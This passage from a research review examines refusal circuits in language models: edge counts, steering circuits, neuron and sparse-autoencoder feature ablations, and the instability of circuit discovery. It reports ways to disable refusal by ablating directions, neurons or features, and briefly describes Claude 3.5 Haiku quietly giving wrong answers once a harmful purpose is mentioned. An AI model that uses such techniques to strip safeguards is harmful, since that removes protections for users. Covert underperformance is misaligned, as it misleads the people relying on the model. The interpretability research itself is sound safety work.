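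These sizes are sensitive to the 85% threshold. At 84%, the two-stage circuit would need 8,199 edges instead of 10,699. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the size at several thresholds. The direct circuit also became less faithful when it grew from 8,699 to 10,699 edges, so faithfulness doesn't always increase with circuit size.

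Part of the two-stage circuit's advantage probably comes from how researchers count edges. Suppose 20 early heads each affect the same 30 late components. A direct circuit needs an edge for every pair, 600 in total. The two-stage circuit passes the whole residual stream from the first stage to the second, so it needs only 20 edges into the middle layer and 30 out of it. The two-stage circuit is a fair description of the model if the late components respond to the heads' combined output, but its lower edge count doesn't mean it uses fewer components.

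The researchers also tested the circuits on full answers to 64 harmful prompts, with a classifier judging whether each answer was a refusal:

| Condition | Refusal rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 98.4% | 95.3–100% |
| Refusal direction removed | 31.3% | 20.3–42.2% |
| Only the two-stage circuit intact | 90.6% | 82.8–96.9% |
| Only a direct circuit of the same size intact | 51.6% | 39.1–64.1% |
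| Two-stage circuit ablated | 3.1% | 0–7.8% |
| Direct circuit of the same size ablated | 6.3% | 1.6–12.5% |

The two-stage circuit therefore preserves more refusals than a direct circuit with the same number of edges, by 39 percentage points (interval 27 to 52). The 21,605-edge circuit did better than the smaller direct one, but the researchers tested it on only 16 prompts. With only that circuit intact, the model refused 12 of them (75%, with a 95% interval of about 48 to 93%), so this test can't show whether the 21,605-edge circuit is worse than the two-stage one.

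Removing the direction left 31.3% of refusals here but only 6.3% in the earlier experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Ablating either circuit stopped more refusals than removing the direction did, which is puzzling because ablation gives only some of the edges their values from the run without the direction. Shi and colleagues similarly found that ablating a circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. One possible reason is that mixing values from two runs creates activations that the model never normally produces.

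### Circuits that carry steering

Another way to find a circuit is to steer the model with the refusal direction, which means adding that vector to the residual stream, or subtracting it, to change the model's behaviour. The researcher compares a steered run with a normal one and looks for the edges that carry the difference to the output. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call the circuit formed by these edges a transmission circuit.

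They steered the model away from refusing and chose 64 prompts on which this worked. They then gave the steered and normal models the same partial answers and compared each model's most likely next token, using only the positions where these differed. This measure covers the whole answer, so it avoids the problems of one based on the first token.

The resulting transmission circuit has 8,000 of the 194,117 edges after the steering point, with an $F$ of 87.1% and an $N$ of 99.7%. On 64 new prompts, steering lowered the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%. When the effect could spread only through the circuit, the rate was 9.4%, and when it could spread only through a random circuit, the rate stayed at 98.4%. Ablating the circuit completely blocked the effect of steering, while ablating the random one left the refusal rate at 7.8%.

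Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, had developed this method of comparing tokens and applied it to refusal in three open models. They wanted to know whether different steering vectors work in the same way, so they compared the difference-in-means direction with two vectors they trained, one to make the desired answers more likely and the other to make the model prefer desired answers over undesired ones. They tested all three vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, but only the difference-in-means vector in Qwen3-8B. They steered the models both to refuse harmless requests and to answer harmful ones.

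For the difference-in-means vector, the smallest circuits that reached an $F$ of 85% had these sizes:

| Model | Edges in the circuit | Edges after the steering point | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 900 | 8,790 | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13,500 | 124,441 | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16,100 | 195,865 | 8.2% |

In Llama, the circuits for the two trained vectors had 12,000 and 16,500 edges. A circuit found with one vector kept most of its faithfulness when used with the others, while a random circuit twice the size did poorly. The vectors are therefore at least partly interchangeable, although they came from different methods.

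These shares are larger than the 4.1% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the two studies count edges differently. In many recent models, several heads share the same keys and values. Cheng and colleagues count these shared keys and values once per group of heads, while the totals in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* match counting them once per head.

### What steering leaves out

Cheng and colleagues tested whether steering works by changing which tokens attention heads attend to (their queries and keys) or what they copy from those tokens (their values and output weights). At each step of the answer, they ran the model without steering and saved its attention patterns, which record how much each head attends to each token. They then ran the steered model with the saved patterns, so steering could change what the heads copied but not how much they attended to each token.

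Freezing the attention patterns reduced the steering effect by only 8.8% on average across the three models. Freezing what the heads copied reduced it by 64%. Steering also acts directly on the MLP blocks, and removing that influence reduced the effect by 45%.

The steering vector works mostly through the heads' copying weights, which turn it into a fixed output vector for each head. The prompt affects only how strongly each head writes its output vector. Removing this contribution alone reduced the effect of steering by 47%, nearly three quarters of the reduction from freezing everything the heads copied. Some of these output vectors are easier to interpret than the steering vector. For one trained steering vector in Gemma 2 2B, the closest tokens were unrelated fragments, but the tokens closest to the heads' output vectors included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety".

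Normal refusal depends on attention patterns much more than steered refusal does. Zhou and colleagues made Llama 2 answer harmful requests by flattening the attention of a few heads, and Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix works partly by drawing heads' attention away from the request. During steering, the researcher supplies the refusal signal directly, so the heads don't have to attend to words like "bomb". A circuit for steering therefore leaves out much of what the model does to recognise a harmful request. It can't include anything before the steering point, because the activations there are the same with and without steering.

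The steering circuits probably aren't minimal either. In the difference-in-means circuit for Llama, about 44% of the edges lead into queries and keys, but freezing every attention pattern reduced the effect of steering by only 11 to 15%, so many of those edges are probably unnecessary. Among the thousand highest-scoring edges, only about 8% lead into queries and keys, while more than half lead into MLP blocks. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study the MLP blocks in depth.

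### Steering with a few coordinates

Cheng and colleagues also removed coordinates from the steering vectors, starting with those whose average gradient showed the least effect on steering. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of the coordinates removed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen3-8B and 96% in Llama.

They also removed coordinates at random, a control that Siu and colleagues' experiments on the refusal direction lacked. In Gemma, steering with the full difference-in-means vector led to harmful answers on 80% of the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench. With about half the coordinates removed, the figure was 78% when they chose the coordinates by gradient and 52% when they chose them at random. With 84% removed, the figures were 77% and 12%. In Llama, however, removing half at random made little difference (80%, compared with 85% for the full vector). Success with half of a refusal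 vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector is sparse. The results with more than 80% of coordinates removed are stronger evidence, because the choice of coordinates matters a great deal there.

In the most extreme case, Llama's difference-in-means vector kept only nine of its 3,072 coordinates and was still almost as good as the full vector at making the model answer harmful requests. But when the nine-coordinate vector was used to make the model refuse harmless requests, the model still answered 95.5% of them, compared with 3% with the full vector. A study that tested only whether the vector suppresses refusal would therefore greatly underestimate how many coordinates are needed to control refusal in both directions.

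Even where sparsification works in both directions, it shows only that a small part of the vector has most of the effect. It doesn't measure how many components read those coordinates, which could feed into thousands of edges.

### Carrying an intervention and producing the behaviour

A circuit that carries the effect of steering may differ from the one that produces the behaviour without steering. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu make this distinction, and their sycophancy experiments in the same model show how large the difference can be.

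Steering against sycophancy needed only a small circuit, which contained 2,998 of the 70,157 edges after the steering point and had an $F$ of 91.6% and an $N$ of 99.7%. A judge model scored answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Steering lowered the mean score from 80.2 to 38.7. Steering through the circuit alone lowered it to 39.4, and steering through a random circuit left it at 79.7.

The researchers then looked for a circuit that explains sycophancy without steering. They gave the model the same questions with two different instructions, one encouraging sycophancy and one discouraging it, and searched for the edges that caused its answers to differ. A circuit of 9,776 edges had an $N$ of 101.1% but an $F$ of only 16.9%. This circuit is a bottleneck, since ablating it removed the sycophancy, but with only this circuit intact the score was 27.4, compared with 82.0 normally.

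A circuit of 99,979 edges was enough to produce sycophantic answers, with a score of 75.1 compared with 80.5 normally. Its $F$ was 76.8%, below the 85% criterion. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has about 936,000 edges if we count them the same way throughout the model, so this circuit contains more than a tenth of them. It is also about 33 times the size of the steering circuit, although the two cover different parts of the model.

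The sycophancy direction also explained only part of the behaviour. In the layer where they steered, the researchers replaced parts of the residual stream with values from the run with the opposite instruction. Replacing only the value along the direction removed 29.7% of the model's preference for sycophantic answers, replacing everything else removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole residual stream removed 80.8%. So steering along the direction changes the behaviour strongly, but most of the information behind the model's normal sycophancy lies outside that direction.

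In the corresponding refusal experiment, restoring one number recovered 94.2% of the lost signal. Refusal may well be much simpler than sycophancy, as this result suggests, but the two tests aren't equivalent. The refusal experiment restored that number after ablating edges that the search had chosen for their effect on it, while the sycophancy experiment compared two runs with different instructions.

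Every refusal circuit that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report comes from a run with the direction removed or from a steered run, and none comes from comparing harmful and harmless prompts. These circuits can leave out components that don't interact with the direction, so a circuit from a harmful–harmless comparison could need far more than 10,699 edges, though it might also need fewer. That comparison would be harder to set up than the one for sycophancy, because the question itself has to change between the harmful and harmless prompts, not only an instruction.

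### One ranking among many

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* does not remove edges from its finished circuits to test whether they are minimal. The circuit sizes come from adding edges in order of score, so even the 699-edge circuit could contain unnecessary edges. The study also covers only one model, and the 64 prompts used to rank the edges might not represent other harmful requests.

A second set of prompts could produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on three simple tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They repeated the whole search on 100 redraws of the data, and also varied the wording of the prompts, the corrupted run and the search settings. The circuits changed greatly under nearly all of these variations. Some of the instability would remain without approximation,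 because even the exact effect of patching an edge varied widely between prompts.

EAP-IG itself adds some instability. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a component's output, even though nearly all of that change may happen in one of the five steps. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a correction, CEAP, that multiplies each step's gradient by the change during that step. With CEAP, circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more.

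The correction doesn't help when the model uses different edges for different wordings. In GPT-2 small, the prompts for one grammar task fell into two groups by template, and the two groups' circuits shared almost no edges. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu acknowledge that EAP-IG finds a high-scoring circuit, which may not be the only one, and a different sample of harmful prompts might give another 699 edges that rebuild the signal just as well.

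## Can refusal be reduced to a few neurons or features?

Edge counts treat a whole MLP block as one component. Some researchers have instead counted the neurons inside each block, or the features they extract from the residual stream. One study reports that about 50 neurons control how a model refuses. Such counts look tiny partly because there are so many neurons and features to choose from.

### How to read a small count

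An MLP neuron reads the residual stream, computes one number (its activation), and adds that number times a fixed vector back to the stream. Qwen3-4B has 350,208 neurons, so 0.1% of them is still 350 neurons, while 0.1% of the heads in Llama-2-7b-chat is one head. A set of MLP neurons also leaves out the attention heads that carry information about "bomb" to the end of the prompt, so it can't be a complete refusal circuit.

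Having so many neurons to search also makes false positives more likely. If a researcher tested each of Qwen3-4B's neurons separately at the 5% significance level, about 17,500 would pass by chance. Testing on new prompts and comparing against random neurons from the same layers is therefore even more important here than it is for heads. The effect also has to show up in the model's full answers.

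### One neuron in a thousand

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, studied eight chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They compared each neuron's average activation on harmful and harmless prompts and selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences, a method they call contrastive neuron attribution. They then ablated these neurons and counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts:

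| Model | Normal | Neurons ablated | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86% | 18% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93% | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 8% | 90% |

The abstract reports that refusals fell by more than half, but this is true of only six of the eight models. Accuracy on exam questions stayed within one percentage point of normal, so the ablation did little general damage.

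However, these rates come from a keyword classifier, which mostly detects refusal phrases. Herring and colleagues also had a judge model rate the answers from 0 (refused) to 1 (complied). The ratings rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models, even though the Llama models' measured refusals fell by an average of 54 percentage points. Many of the Llama answers probably lost the refusal phrases but still gave the user little help.

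The measured refusal rates also vary for reasons the paper doesn't explain. In a second experiment on 100 harmful prompts, the unmodified Llama 3.2 1B refused 43% of the time instead of 90%. Herring and colleagues attribute such differences to using fewer prompts to find the neurons, but that can't affect a model with no neurons ablated.

They report no comparison with random neurons. This matters because the selected neurons are mostly in the last few layers, where many neurons directly affect the next word. This late position isn't specific to refusal. In Llama 3.2 1B, the last three layers contained 87% of the top 200 refusal neurons, but also 86.5% of the top neurons for naming capital cities and 82.5% of those for a grammar task.

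Herring and colleagues found similar late neurons in the base versions of these models, but ablating them didn't change refusals much. They conclude that finetuning turns an existing structure into a refusal gate. But seven of the eight base models refused at most about 20% of the prompts before ablation, so there was little refusal to remove. The individual neurons also changed, with the base and chat versions sharing only 17 of their top 200 refusal neurons in Llama 3.2 1B and 28 in Qwen2.5 3B.

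The paper also claims that the refusal direction breaks down into fewer than 0.1% of MLP neurons. Its experiments provide evidence for a high $N$, at least for refusal phrases, but not for a high $F$. They don't measure how much these neurons write along the direction, or whether the neurons can produce a refusal when the rest of the model is ablated.

### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

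Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, report a much smaller set. They gave each neuron a score that combines how strongly its output vector favours refusing first words over complying ones and how much its activation changes when they garble the harmful word in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B they selected the top 50 neurons, or 0.014% of the model's neurons, all in the last fifth of the layers.

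Liu and colleagues used better controls. Ablating the 50 neurons lowered the refusal score, which is based on the logits of the first word, by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new prompts. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the score by only 0.2%. When the researchers patched the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones, the model refused all six requests. As with the six heads in Llama 2, this shows that the neurons can trigger a refusal when the rest of the model is working.

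The ablation changed the form of 80% of the model's responses to 520 harmful prompts, but only three responses complied, all with disclaimers. In 296 cases (57%), the model stopped saying that it was unable to assist and instead warned that the act was illegal and unethical, still without giving instructions. Another 96 responses (18%) were unclear, and some of these began an article or story on the topic before changing course. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which refusal template the model uses, not whether it refuses. The model still gave these warnings when they ablated 500 neurons.

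Another table in the same paper seems to contradict this, reporting that ablating the 50 neurons made the model comply with 12 of 14 prompts it had refused. Those answers were limited to 60 tokens, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results. One possible explanation is that the second test counted any answer without a stock refusal as compliance.

Liu and colleagues chose 50 as a round number above the point, at about 37 neurons, where the effect seemed to level off on the original prompts. On the 200 new prompts, the effect kept growing past 50. The score fell by 40% with 20 neurons ablated, 57% with 50, 64% with 100 and 71% with 200. Ablating ten neurons lowered it by only 1.8%, although ten had lowered it by 56% in the paper's comparison with other selection methods, so the smallest sets seem to depend heavily on the prompts. The selected neurons also depend on the refusing word used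 in the score, since a score based on an entirely different word selected a set that shared only 30% of its neurons with the original.

Results also differ between models. Ablating 50 neurons lowered the score by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but had no effect in Gemma 2 9B. Liu and colleagues suggest that in some models most of the refusal signal is already in the residual stream before the last layer, so the late MLP neurons have less influence over it.

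They also compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after finetuning. All the changes above their threshold were in the attention layers, and none were in the 50 neurons they had identified. They infer that finetuning trained the attention layers to send a safety signal through existing neurons. If so, the neurons are the last part of a longer mechanism, and a circuit made only of them would leave out what activates them.

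### Which selection methods find neurons that matter?

Both studies depend on a method for ranking neurons. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods. Its unit is a row of a weight matrix in an attention or MLP layer, which produces one number in that layer's output. Setting the row to zero permanently silences that number. These units differ slightly from the neurons above, and there are more of them because each block has several weight matrices.

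They compared seven methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients (IG) and a combination of the two are attribution methods, which estimate how much each row contributes to the output. Three others ranked rows by the size of their weights, the size of their activations or a mixture of both, and the last ranked rows at random.

In the first test, they removed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text well. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was between 66 and 830 with the attribution methods, about 140,000 with activation size and about 360,000 with the mixture. The last two methods had evidently ranked essential rows as unimportant.

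The second test tried to make models refuse more, the opposite of the neuron ablations. Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that push the model towards complying with harmful requests more than with harmless ones, and zeroed them. They did this for five kinds of request in four chat models.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the attribution methods raised the refusal rate for hate and crime requests to between 82 and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of matched harmless requests. Ranking by activation size did the opposite and lowered the refusal rate for hate requests from 49% to 12%. To check whether the particular rows mattered, and not only their layers, Eswar and colleagues also zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer:

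| Kind of request | Refusals, rows chosen by LRP | Refusals, random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

The random figures are averages over only three sets, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much. The medical and legal results deserve less weight because they required zeroing about 10% of all rows, which left the model unable to solve school maths problems. Zeroing the 1 to 2% of rows for hate and crime still lowered maths accuracy by 22 to 34 percentage points. The model also refused 57 to 88% of a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, up from 30%.

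The study shows that a stable ranking can still be wrong. Ranking by activation size gave almost the same order with 8 samples of text as with 128 (a rank correlation of 0.994), but it was among the worst methods. Likewise, Liu and colleagues found that 47 of their 50 neurons were the same in two halves of their prompts, which shows that their method is consistent, but the evidence that the neurons matter comes from the ablation and its random control.

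The audit didn't test Herring and colleagues' method, which compares activations on two kinds of prompt and so differs from ranking by activation size. Liu and colleagues tried a similar method, ranking neurons only by how much their activations changed. Ablating the top 50 had less effect than ablating the top 10, because some of the additional neurons opposed refusal. Herring and colleagues' 0.1% may also include neurons that oppose refusal or only respond to the topic.

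Eswar and colleagues also found that the two best methods, LRP and IG, mostly picked different rows. The methods' top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3 to 6% (shared rows as a share of all rows on either list), compared with 0.5% between LRP and a random ranking. Both sets made the models refuse, so different small sets can have this effect, and Eswar and colleagues explicitly don't claim that theirs is necessary or unique. They cite a study that found a single MLP neuron sufficient for refusal, but many other neurons could be sufficient too.

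Neurons that affect refusal do not necessarily specialise in it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) identified neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B that affect whether the model remarks that it is being tested. Neurons that write strongly along refusal directions were 4.1 to 6.5 times as common among these neurons as in random groups from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random groups had as many.

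### Features instead of neurons

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each residual-stream vector as a combination of a few of them. Each direction is a feature. In symbols,

$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon,$$

where $h$ is the vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is how active the feature is, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the SAE fails to capture. Most $z_i$ are 0 at any one token. In one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, roughly 40 to 80 features are active at a time out of about 65,000 per layer.

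Ablating a set of features $S$ removes their contribution and leaves everything else, including the error, as it was:

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i.$$

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for refusal features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started with features whose directions were close to the refusal direction. For each harmful prompt, they then filtered this list greedily, testing the features in random blocks of five and discarding any block that had little effect on the probability that the answer would begin with "I". They did this in three random orders and kept only the features that survived all three.

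Across 861 harmful prompts, this left 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. With these features ablated, Llama gave harmful answers to 70% of the prompts and Gemma to 33%, as judged by a harmful-content classifier. With the same number of random active features ablated, Llama gave harmful answers to none of the prompts and Gemma to five.

The totals may reflect the starting lists more than refusal itself. From the paper's description, Llama's starting list also seems to have contained about 110 features. If so, the filtering shortened the list for individual prompts but kept every feature for at least one prompt. Gemma's larger total comes from a much longer starting list and still accounts for only a third of the prompts.

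### Features that wake up

Prakash and colleagues then checked whether the remaining features were active on the prompts where they were supposed to matter. They found that 77 of Llama's features and 1,656 of Gemma's had an activation of 0. Ablating an inactive feature should have no effect, because its term in the formula is already 0. Yet leaving these features out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts with harmful answers from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma.

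They attribute this to self-repair, in which silent features in later layers become active and restore the refusal unless the researchers ablate them too. In the Llama chat model, 74% of the silent features became active after the researchers ablated the active ones. These features are the kind of dormant backup that noising and denoising would both miss.

Some details don't fit the idea that these features are simply a backup for refusal. In Llama, about 97% of the features that became active after the ablation did so at the token that marks the start of the text, and about 31% of the silent features had descriptions related to punctuation or programming. The ablation may have disturbed the model in ways that have little to do with refusal. The evidence for a backup is better in Gemma, where amplifying these features during harmless requests made the model call meditation illegal and decline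 to discuss it. In Llama, amplifying them produced only garbled text with repeated uses of "no".

### Which kind of minimal?

Prakash and colleagues call their result a minimal faithful set, but like Siu and colleagues' blocks, it is a set whose ablation stops refusal. Looking for such sets finds backups better than looking for the smallest faithful circuit, but it doesn't show which features are enough to make the model refuse.

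We can still apply Hadad and colleagues' four notions by asking whether a smaller set would also stop the refusal. Local minimality would require testing each feature separately. Prakash and colleagues tested features in blocks of five, so up to four features in a block could be unnecessary. They also tested each block only once, so a block they kept early could have become unnecessary later. The set is closest to quasi-minimal, the weakest notion, but their tests don't establish even that, because they never removed a single feature on its own.

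A stricter test would be computationally feasible in Llama. Testing each of the 110 features once on all 861 prompts would take about 95,000 runs. Repeating this until no more features could be removed would give a locally minimal set for each prompt.

Even then, the set would depend on the SAE used. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features, so another SAE could give a different list and count. The features are also hard to interpret. Most had descriptions involving programming or punctuation, and when human annotators assigned features to categories of harm, their labels agreed with the features' activations only 13% of the time.

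A feature that is active whenever a model refuses may not contribute to the refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes such a feature in a model that declines factual questions it can't answer. The feature is associated with apologies and was active on 97% of these refusals, but amplifying it produced no apologetic openings. A different feature controlled the first word of the refusal.

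### One refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, instead studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as Anthropic's lightweight production model. It normally answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly. When the user mentioned a harmful purpose before asking, the model didn't openly refuse, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

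A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases, which suggests that the harmful purpose usually didn't change which answer the model represented as correct. The problem arose later, in the attention heads that select an answer.

An attention head's query comes from the current position and its keys from earlier tokens. In ordinary questions, a query-side feature for needing an answer matches the key-side feature for the correct answer, so the head attends to the right option. When the user has mentioned a harmful purpose, a query-side refusal feature interacts with key-side harm-detection features to lower the right option's attention score, and the head often selects the wrong one. The interaction between the refusal and harm-detection features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs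 of features.

The refusal feature is usually active when Claude detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing this one feature restored accuracy to 93%, as did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option didn't reliably help. Amplifying that feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but required intervening in more layers and starting earlier. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm across many layers before passing the result to the refusal feature.

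This would make the refusal feature a bottleneck, like the refusal direction in open models. Counting only this feature leaves out the attention heads it acts on and the components that detect harm, which may be numerous. The result also shows that a refusal feature can work by changing what attention heads attend to. A search limited to late MLP neurons, like Liu and colleagues', would miss those heads.

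Goel and colleagues' evidence is preliminary, and they ask readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. They studied wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and the refusal feature may matter less when Claude openly refuses the bomb request. They found that their SAE-like dictionary misses some of what interacts with this feature. The base model answered every question correctly even when the user mentioned a harmful purpose, so the wrong answers began during finetuning. They don't know whether finetuning created the mechanism or extended one that already existed.

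## Do all refusals run through the same circuit?

If a model uses different components for different refusals, as Claude 3.5 Haiku may do, the size of a refusal circuit depends on which prompts the researcher includes.

As an invented example, suppose a model refuses bomb requests with a circuit of 300 edges and phishing requests with another circuit of 300 edges, and the two circuits share 100 edges. A researcher who mixes both kinds of prompt needs 500 edges, although no single refusal uses more than 300. A researcher who uses only bomb requests gets 300 edges, too few to explain refusal in general.

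EAP-IG ranks edges by their mean score over all prompts. If a tenth of the prompts are about phishing, an edge that scores 5 on those and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 on every prompt. The circuit can therefore leave out much of what the model needs to refuse a rare kind of request and still look faithful on average.

### One faithful circuit for two tasks

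The researchers behind *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* mixed tasks on purpose to see whether faithfulness would reveal it. They used four tasks: the Mary and John sentences, addition, remembering which object is in which box, and continuing a repeated sequence. For each task, and for half-and-half mixtures of two tasks, they ran EAP-IG, kept the top 5% of edges and measured $F$ on new prompts. These are the results for addition and boxes in Llama 3.1 8B:

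| Prompts used to find the circuit | $F$ on addition | $F$ on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 92% | −17% |
| Boxes only | 12% | 60% |
| Half of each | 92% | 70% |

The addition and boxes circuits don't work on each other's task, so the model seems to do the two tasks in different ways. The third circuit works on both. Its edges suggest that it combines two mechanisms, though its scores don't. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the boxes circuit, and 2% are in neither.

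The addition circuit also can't be minimal in any strong sense. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges. It still does addition equally well, so the other 57% must be unnecessary, or at least replaceable by edges from the boxes circuit.

The researchers then looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, such as Mary and John sentences with three people instead of two, and found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. One of the largest drops was in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had an $F$ of 93% on that task and 27% when the question was about the eighth object.

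They also compared the circuits' edges using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so it is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. The hypothetical bomb and phishing circuits would have an index of 100/500, or 0.2. The median was 0.54 for pairs whose circuits worked on each other's variant and 0.45 for pairs whose circuits failed in both directions, so overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same job. Two random sets of 5% of the edges would have an index of about 0.03, so even circuits that can't replace each other share far more edges than chance predicts.

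Their remedy is to group prompts by edge scores and then find one circuit per group. In the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the grouping largely separated the two variants. The circuits from these groups divided clearly between the variants in four of the seven pairs, while circuits from random groups showed a division in two pairs. In the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. A researcher could group harmful prompts in the same way and check whether the groups match kinds of harm, kinds of wording, or neither.

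### Components that every task needs

A refusal circuit could also contain components that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning the same components recur across prompts for one task, and specific, meaning that ablating a circuit damages its own task more than others. They studied six tasks in five models, with 1,000 prompts per task. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its prompts. The table shows their results with EAP-IG.

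| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Jaccard index between circuits for different tasks | 0.56 | Near 0 for most pairs |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but not specific. For example, ablating another task's circuit lowers accuracy on addition about as much as one would expect from ablating the addition circuit itself. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Neuron circuits are specific but barely consistent. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so using features doesn't solve the problem.

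None of the six tasks involves refusal, but both problems could affect refusal circuits. The 699 edges that rebuild the refusal signal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could connect components that the model also uses for ordinary questions, and comparing them with random edges wouldn't reveal this. A better control would compare them with a circuit of the same size for an unrelated task. By contrast, the 2,538 features that Prakash and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B are a union over 861 prompts, and each prompt may use only a small part of that union. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to interventions on directions, which leave most of each component's output intact.

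The circuit found also depends heavily on the method. Li and Subramani repeated the search with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces EAP-IG's gradients with a different way of tracing importance back through the model. For the same task, the head-and-block circuits from the two methods had a Jaccard index of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Two studies may therefore disagree about which components produce refusal only because they used different methods.

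### New samples and new wordings

Even with the same method and task, drawing new prompts changes the circuit found. When Méloux and colleagues resampled their data at random, with some prompts repeated and others missing, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The circuits were less stable in larger models.

New wordings can change the circuit more. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that prompts with different templates used different circuits on all three tasks tested, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. It argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. It also argues that nobody can reliably predict how steering with a known circuit will affect the model's response to a new phrasing. The researchers found no strong evidence that training a model to use fewer connections makes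 it use one circuit for every template.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Different phrasings can share a circuit, and the grammar prompts in GPT-2 small formed only two groups. Both models are also very small by current standards. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues found one direction that worked across harmful requests from several datasets, so at least some of the computation is shared across wordings. But Tan's eight heads in Gemma 2B seemed to matter for only one form of prompt, so the components that feed the direction may well depend on the wording.

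Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, found a way to guarantee some stability. They delete each prompt from the dataset at random with probability $p$, run an ordinary discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if it is selected in clearly more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing up to

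$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

prompts would not change the decision to include it. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, their default for image models, $r$ is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. With $p = 0.99$ it would cover 59, but the discovery method would then see only a hundredth of the prompts in each run, so this needs a large dataset.

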